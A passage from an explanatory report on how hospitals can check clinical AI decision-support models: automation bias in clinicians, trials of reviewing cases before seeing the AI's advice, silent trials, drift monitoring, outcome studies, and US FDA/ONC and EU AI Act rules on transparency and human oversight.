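Other replies are about responsibility. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports that two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, think people must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes, because somebody has to weigh a patient's circumstances and answer for the outcome. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Axios for *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop".

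Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, agree with the JAMA essay that a reviewing clinician is not a reliable failsafe, but they see this as a reason to hold developers to account. They describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst when an AI flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to needless and harmful care, but if she overrules it, she has to write a justification and exposes the patient to harm if the AI is right. She therefore has good reasons to defer to the AI even when she thinks it is wrong.

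These positions are more compatible than they sound. A hospital can keep a doctor responsible for the decision because someone should be accountable to the patient for it. But it shouldn't count her review as a safety measure unless it has evidence that she catches errors.

### Judging the case before seeing the advice

The most popular remedy is for clinicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues overstate their results when they call them "clear evidence" for this. Half of their participants judged each photo unaided and then saw the advice, while the others saw the advice first and then reconsidered with it hidden. By the second round, accuracy was about the same in both groups, for lay people and physicians alike. Seeing the advice first increased the share of deferential participants in most conditions, by 19 percentage points among physicians who read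 written explanations. But that measure mixes trust with lack of knowledge, and the increase among lay people was not significant.

Two other trials were no more encouraging. Researchers at Stanford and Microsoft had 70 physicians work through written cases with AI. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* gives the average scores:

| | Score |
|---|---|
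| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did better by 8.9% on the final diagnosis and next steps. In the other trial, which Bihorac describes, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became less and less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues also cite earlier research in which diagnostic software's suggestions helped physicians most if they arrived before the physicians had formed a hypothesis. It isn't surprising that seeing the AI's answer early helps when the AI is usually right.

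In the Stanford and Microsoft trial, an analysis of 58 exchanges also found that the AI's answer contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, but only 3% of the time when it answered before the physician did. A physician who tells the AI what she suspects may therefore mistake its agreement for independent confirmation when the AI is partly repeating her. She can avoid this by giving it only the clinical findings.

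Recording a clinician's judgement before she sees the AI's advice is still useful, even if it doesn't make her more accurate, because otherwise nobody can tell whether she agreed with the AI or followed it. By comparing these records with the final diagnoses, a hospital can count how often its staff correct the AI's errors and how often they abandon their own right answers. It needs both counts to decide whether review is helping.

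### Showing uncertainty

Xu and colleagues also propose showing users how uncertain the AI is about each case, but they did not test this. Every group that saw a prediction also saw the model's confidence, even in the simplest display. Only two of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed used explanations based on uncertainty.

Showing clinicians a model's confidence might work better than showing them a heat map. When Chapagai and colleagues tested chest X-ray models, a network's confidence separated correct flags from false alarms better than its heat maps did at every site, although neither did it well. But some language models stay highly confident when they are wrong, and a high score might persuade clinicians to look less closely at an error. An experiment like Jabbour's, with confidence in place of the heat map, is needed to test whether clinicians would make good use of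 even a reliable score.

In the review of imaging studies, the two designs that helped both made agreement with the AI less automatic. One deliberately added friction to the decision, and the other presented contrasting explanations, as in a court case. Two positive studies are weak evidence for buying a product, but they suggest that an explanation meant to make clinicians think again will work differently from one meant to convince them.

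### Training

Training clinicians to be critical of AI has not been shown to be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, in which all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

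One case described a woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, and weakness that worsened through the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the connection between nerves and muscles. The altered advice suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves themselves, and supported it with the result of a test that did not appear in the case. A physician could have caught the error by checking the case for the test.

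According to Bihorac, physicians given the altered advice averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap on the altered ones was about 23 points. Everyone took the 20-hour course, so the trial can't show whether training helped, but physicians given altered advice still scored much lower after it.

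An AI tool may teach students more if it asks them questions before giving them answers. Bihorac describes a trial in China in which fourth-year medical students practised on difficult cases. A week after the researchers took the tools away, they tested the students on a new case. Of the students whose AI had at first only asked them to explain their reasoning, 24.6% solved it, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers from the start and 9% of those who had practised without AI. The test used only one case, and the analysis left out more than a fifth of the students who enrolled, so the figures could easily change in a larger trial. The trial also did not test whether the students could recognise wrong advice.

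A hospital could test that on its own staff before it relies on them as a safeguard. In a simulation, it could give clinicians past cases with confirmed diagnoses, attaching wrong advice to some and right advice to the rest. It should count how often they adopt the wrong diagnosis as well as how often they are right, so it doesn't mistake a floor effect for resistance. The cases with right advice matter just as much, because a clinician who rejected all advice would catch every error.

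## Checks in hospitals and the rules that govern them

A hospital can use a simulation with planted errors to see how its staff respond to wrong advice. To learn how often the model will give wrong advice, the hospital needs results from its own patients.

| When | Who checks | What they can find out | What they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before purchase | Committee | Whom the model is for and how it did elsewhere | How it does here |
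| Silent trial | Data team | Accuracy, calibration and number of alerts on local patients | How staff will respond |
| At the bedside | Nurse or doctor | Whether the inputs are right and other evidence agrees | How often the model is wrong |
| After launch | Monitoring team | Whether inputs, alerts and results are changing | What would have happened without the model |

### Before staff see any alerts

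A purchasing committee works mainly from documents, and should first check whether the developers built the model for the hospital's intended use. Mingels (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, cites the misuse of INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool that estimates the risk that breast cancer will come back in patients who have finished curative treatment. Some people used it instead to help choose the first treatment, and its recommendations were inadequate.

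Mingels interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands about what a model's documents should contain. The interviewees found none of the three existing formats they discussed sufficient alone: Model Cards, which Google devised for developers; Model Facts, a version for clinicians that resembles a drug's fact box; and TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for journal articles. Clinicians wanted to know where the training patients came from and whom the developers had left out, so that they could compare those patients with their own. They found the AUROC hard to use and wanted specific warnings about misuse. They also preferred a short summary inside the software they already had, with more detail for anyone who wanted it.

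Only eight of the 26 clinicians the team invited took part, and all eight worked at academic or specialist centres, so these may be the wishes of people with an unusual interest in AI. The study also didn't test whether better documents lead to better decisions.

Even excellent documents report results from other hospitals' patients. In a 2025 Health Affairs paper, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals and found that about 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Federal figures for 2024 were higher, at roughly four in five for accuracy and three in four for bias. But hospitals reported their own testing, and a yes could mean anything from a long trial to a quick look at some old cases.

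In a silent trial, such as the one by Dutta and colleagues, the software scores patients as they arrive but hides the scores from staff. Nobody acts on the scores, so the model can't affect the outcomes. A silent trial also tests whether each input reaches the model in time, which is hard to learn from old records. For example, a finished record may list a lactate result under the time a nurse drew the blood, although the laboratory reported it an hour later. A test on that record would give the model the result an hour early.

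*Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) advises developers to decide in advance what a model does when some of its inputs are missing. For example, a model that normally combines vital signs with doctors' notes should fall back on the vital signs in a defined way when there are no notes. A hospital can check this by deleting the notes from some test records and seeing what happens to the scores.

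Silent trials raise an ethical problem if the model works, because the software may detect that a patient is in danger without alerting her nurse. The hospital should therefore decide beforehand how many cases it needs, and stop the trial when it has them.

### At the bedside

A nurse can't measure a model's accuracy from one alert, but she can ask whether her patient resembles the patients the hospital tested it on. Melissa Beebe had this kind of doubt about her patient with leukaemia. Leukaemia changes the white cell count, which many sepsis models use, so she needed to know how accurate the model was for patients with blood cancers. The hospital could have measured that in advance and shown the result next to the alert.

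She can also check the inputs. Software often carries the last known value forward, so a score at noon may depend on a blood pressure reading taken at six in the morning. Measuring it again takes a minute.

Finally, she can look for other evidence, but it has to be new. If low blood pressure raised the score, the same low blood pressure is not a second reason to believe the alert. For a finding that the model did not use, there is a simple rule:

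odds after the finding = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a finding is in patients with the condition than in patients without it. Suppose 14% of sepsis alerts are correct, so the odds are 0.14 / 0.86, or 0.16. A finding that is five times as common in septic patients raises the odds to 0.81, a probability of 45%. One that is a fifth as common lowers the probability to 3%. This calculation assumes that the finding is independent of the model's inputs. Few findings in sick patients are completely independent, so the true change will usually be smaller.

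A clinician has to check the treatment separately, as Adam Hart did when he noticed the dialysis catheter.

Hospitals should be careful about displaying the model's certainty to help with these checks. Bakumenko and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians saw a certainty score as a sort of explanation. A poorly calibrated score will mislead them as an unfaithful explanation would.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

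Once a model is in use, people at a hospital may find it hard to agree on when its results are bad enough to switch it off. Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, proposes deciding this beforehand through three promises, each tied to evidence and to a condition that counts as breaking it.

| Promise | Evidence | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Accuracy and calibration for all patients | Results differ materially from those at launch |
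| Scope and equity | The same measures for each subgroup | A subgroup's results differ materially |
| Shift and uncertainty | How uncertain the model is, or how often it abstains | Uncertainty differs materially |

The vendor produces the evidence, and the hospital's governance team and clinical safety officer verify it every year and after an update or a change in the hospital's patients. A breach can lead to recalibration, retraining, the exclusion of a subgroup or suspension. Kelly calls the arrangement contractual but does not mean it to settle legal liability.

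Gathering this evidence doesn't require seeing inside the model. Kelly thinks that interpretable outputs help persuade clinicians to try a model, but that hospitals should decide whether to deploy it based on evidence of its performance.

The word "materially" is the weak point. Kelly notes that many of these measures have no accepted threshold, and suggests that a breach could be a statistically significant rise in calibration error. But significance depends heavily on the hospital's size. If a model predicts 100 events in a year, chance alone could easily produce 80 to 120, so a small hospital would not notice a 15% error. If it predicts 10,000, a 2% error would be statistically significant but might not matter. A fixed limit, such as a maximum share of missed cases, would make more sense for hospitals of either size.

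Another gap is that the proposal compares results with those at launch, so a model that was badly calibrated then can stay that way without a breach. The proposal is a viewpoint article illustrated with an invented case, so nobody yet knows whether hospitals that adopted it would catch more failures.

### Drift, and why a useful model can look broken

Distribution shift that develops after launch is usually called drift. It can happen because the patients change, a laboratory switches to a new test, or doctors start ordering cultures earlier. Bakumenko and colleagues recommend building the software to record every input, prediction and outcome, so that a hospital can check each of them for drift.

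Inputs and alerts are the quickest to check. If the share of patients with no lactate result or the number of alerts per day doubles in a week, the team can investigate that same week. Neither change proves that the model has become less accurate. To find out, the team has to wait for the outcomes and recalculate sensitivity, positive predictive value and calibration.

Those outcomes can mislead, because staff are now acting on the alerts. For example, a perfectly calibrated model might flag 1,000 of 10,000 patients with a risk of 30% and give the other 9,000 a risk of 2%. Early treatment might then prevent a third of the events among the flagged patients.

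| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Staff act on the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Events in flagged patients | 300 | 200 |
| Events in other patients | 180 | 180 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 63% | 53% |
| Observed / expected events | 1.00 | 0.79 |

The alerts have prevented 100 events, and this has made every measure of the model's performance worse. A monitoring team that overlooked the cause might recalibrate the model and lower the flagged patients' predicted risk from 30% to 20%. If the hospital raises an alert only at 25% or above, the alerts and the early treatment they prompt would then stop, and the 100 events would no longer be prevented.

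The opposite can happen too. If doctors withdraw treatment from patients with a high predicted risk of death, more of those patients will die, and the model will look accurate.

In the example, events fell only among flagged patients. A team that sees this pattern should suspect that treatment is preventing events before it suspects drift, and check whether flagged patients are now getting treatment earlier. It can also have doctors judge whether the condition was present when the alert fired, instead of counting later deaths that treatment may have prevented. The clearest test is to withhold the alert for a small, randomly chosen share of patients, but some of them could be harmed, so this needs ethical approval. At the least, a hospital should keep the results of its silent trial, since it can't easily collect such data again.

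### Whether patients do better

A model can stay accurate for years without helping anyone, so hospitals check whether it helps, mostly by comparing patients before and after launch. Boussina and colleagues made this comparison for COMPOSER with 6,217 septic patients in San Diego. After the launch, the in-hospital death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier data (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5). Staff also completed the standard set of early treatments more often, by 5 percentage points.

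*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports a similar comparison, with less clear results, in two children's emergency departments that had tailored a vendor's model to their own work. An alert interrupted the nurse, and clinicians then met briefly to discuss the child. The model performed worse than the vendor had reported once the researchers accounted for the threshold and timing of the alerts.

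| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits | 268,102 | 331,061 |
| Children with sepsis | 741 | 1,114 |
| Average time to first antibiotic | 112 minutes | 102 minutes |
| Deaths within 30 days | 45 (6.1%) | 52 (4.7%) |
| Days out of intensive care | 6 | 5 |

Children also got their first large dose of fluid about 17 minutes sooner, a statistically significant change. The change for antibiotics was borderline, and the fall in deaths was not significant. From the counts, the true change in the death rate could plausibly be anything from a fall of 3.5 percentage points to a rise of 0.7. The study would have needed about 4,000 septic children in each period to reliably detect a fall in deaths of the size observed. Children also had slightly fewer days out of intensive care, though that could be chance as well.

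Even a significant fall in deaths would have been hard to interpret, because sepsis diagnoses rose from 28 to 34 per 10,000 visits. If the alerts led doctors to diagnose milder cases, the death rate among septic children would fall without any lives being saved. Deaths fell by 23% as a share of septic children, but by only 6% as a share of all visits, from 16.8 to 15.7 per 100,000. Most of the apparent improvement may therefore come from a change in which children were diagnosed with sepsis.

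A second problem with before-and-after studies is that other things change at the same time. The children's study began in January 2021, during the pandemic, so the infections going around probably differed between the two periods. Hospitals also tend to introduce an alert together with training and new protocols, and the comparison can't separate their effects from the model's. The San Diego result has the same problem, although it is somewhat stronger because it was statistically adjusted for earlier trends.

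A hospital group could test the alerts better, at little extra cost, by switching them on in one department after another, in random order. It could then compare departments with and without the alerts in the same month. It should count outcomes among all patients, or among all patients above a certain score, so that extra diagnoses can't make the model look better than it is.

### The US test: can a clinician review the basis?

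In the US, what a model has to show clinicians depends partly on whether it is legally a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software is not a device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works with ordinary medical information about a patient, or with sources such as guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
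4. It lets her independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

Software that fails a criterion is a device, so the FDA can require its maker to show that it is safe and effective. Models that analyze X-rays or photos of skin always fail the first criterion, so the fourth matters mainly for models that use patients' records.

The agency's current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is guidance and therefore not binding. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript, gives the full text of the version from 29 January. To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends showing the clinician:

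- the software's purpose, and its intended users and patients
- which inputs it needs and how to obtain them
- how the developers built and tested it, in plain language, with enough about the data and results for her to judge whether they apply to her patients
- the relevant facts about this patient, including any missing or unexpected inputs

An opaque model can provide everything on this list, and the FDA names AI among the methods a developer might summarise. But the FDA also wants the clinician to understand how the software's logic applied to the patient. One of its examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The FDA counts this software as a device partly because the doctor can't tell which inputs it used, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

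A developer could probably fix this with better documentation and a list of the most influential features. The guidance includes no test of whether such a list reflects how the model reached its output, so an opaque model might pass with an explanation that is only plausible.

For a sepsis alert, no explanation would be enough. The FDA does not accept that a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation when a decision is urgent, because she is unlikely to have time and automation bias grows under pressure. It lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alert as a device. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth in 2026 but still hasn't defined "time-critical". Its examples give some idea of where the line falls:

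| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA treats it as a device |
|---|---|
| Risk of a future heart attack or similar event | Risk of such an event in the next 24 hours |
| Risk of death 90 days or a year after a lung transplant | Risk of death in hospital, from near real-time measurements |
| Choice of care for chronic back pain | Choice of care for back pain after an injury |

The law rests on the assumption that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation will not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. Jabbour's experiment gives reason to doubt this, because biased predictions misled clinicians who could see the evidence and were not rushed by an emergency.

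The FDA may not have reviewed a product that the guidance classes as a device, so a hospital should ask the vendor whether the agency has authorised this version, and for which patients. It should also ask about updates. Kelly describes a plan that device makers can agree with the FDA in advance, listing the changes they expect to make, how they will test each one and what result it must achieve. An update that passes the vendor's test may still make the product perform worse at a particular hospital, so the hospital should repeat its own checks after every update.

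### The label that US rules are about to drop

A separate set of rules covers electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for this software, but more than 96% of US hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

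Since January 2025, certified software that includes a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, which ONC calls source attributes. They include who developed and funded the tool, its intended use, its training data, its known risks, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) says users must get them in plain language, on the screen or through a link. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures to a nutrition label.

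An opaque model can easily meet this requirement, because the label describes how developers built and tested the model, and they can write it without explaining any individual score. Someone who read a properly completed label for a sepsis model could have learned that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, or that its developers had defined sepsis by billing codes.

ONC has now abolished the label requirement. Its final rule, HTI-5, takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the label remains compulsory for a few more weeks. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools and keep the information up to date. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria. The final rule removes only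 14, but it drops the label as proposed.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons. Clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, compliance was expensive, and ONC considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. A large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some pointed out that the labels' main readers were the hospital's purchasing and safety teams, who have more time to read them than nurses on shift.

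ONC's first point is plausible, and clinicians told Mingels they wanted short summaries. But this supports improving the display and doesn't show that the information was useless to a committee. The FDA is also only a partial substitute, because its device rules don't cover software that meets the four criteria. For that software, the FDA's guidance doesn't require developers to keep measuring how well the model works after launch.

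Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power.

The article also recommends that hospitals record how often staff overrule a model. Its example is a pilot scheme in which AI helps decide whether Medicare, the US health programme mainly for older people, will pay for certain treatments. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human reviewers then approved 58% of the rest, bringing the total to 84%. Without such records, nobody would know how often the reviewers disagreed with the AI, though the records don't prove that the reviewers were right.

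### The European Union's AI Act

The EU regulates these models more directly. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale, as most diagnostic software does. According to Kelly, the duties for developers of high-risk AI include using representative data and looking for bias (Article 10), declaring and testing the model's accuracy (Article 15), and collecting evidence on how it performs after sale (Article 72).

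Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe its accuracy, its known limits and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Where the system can provide information that helps to explain its output, developers must include it. The Act doesn't define how much transparency is enough. A developer could reasonably argue that an opaque model with calibrated risk estimates, clear instructions and good subgroup data meets Article 13, since a doctor can interpret "30% risk" without knowing how the network calculated it. Courts and regulators could still read the article more strictly.

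Article 14 of the Act requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and ignore, override or stop it. Under Article 26, the hospital must give this job to people with the necessary training and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. A protocol like the one at Beebe's hospital, where a nurse needed a doctor's approval to override an alert, would be hard to defend if the nurse were the assigned overseer. But the Act does not require evidence that overseers catch errors, and the experiments cast doubt on whether they do.

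Article 86 gives patients a right to an explanation when AI is used for one of a list of sensitive purposes, including emergency triage. The right does not cover a model that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. A patient can ask for an explanation when a decision based on the system's output significantly affects her and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or rights. The hospital must then explain the role the AI played and the main elements of the decision. A doctor who weighed the model's score against other findings can give her reasons even though the model is opaque, but if staff simply followed the score, the hospital will have very little to tell the patient.

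The timetable is less settled than the duties. As passed, the Act applies the high-risk rules to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules until December 2027 at the latest for listed uses and August 2028 at the latest for medical devices. Under either timetable, the rules do not yet apply to a diagnostic model that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. A hospital that uses AI for emergency triage, which is a listed use, should check which date applies, because its duties have already begun under the original timetable.
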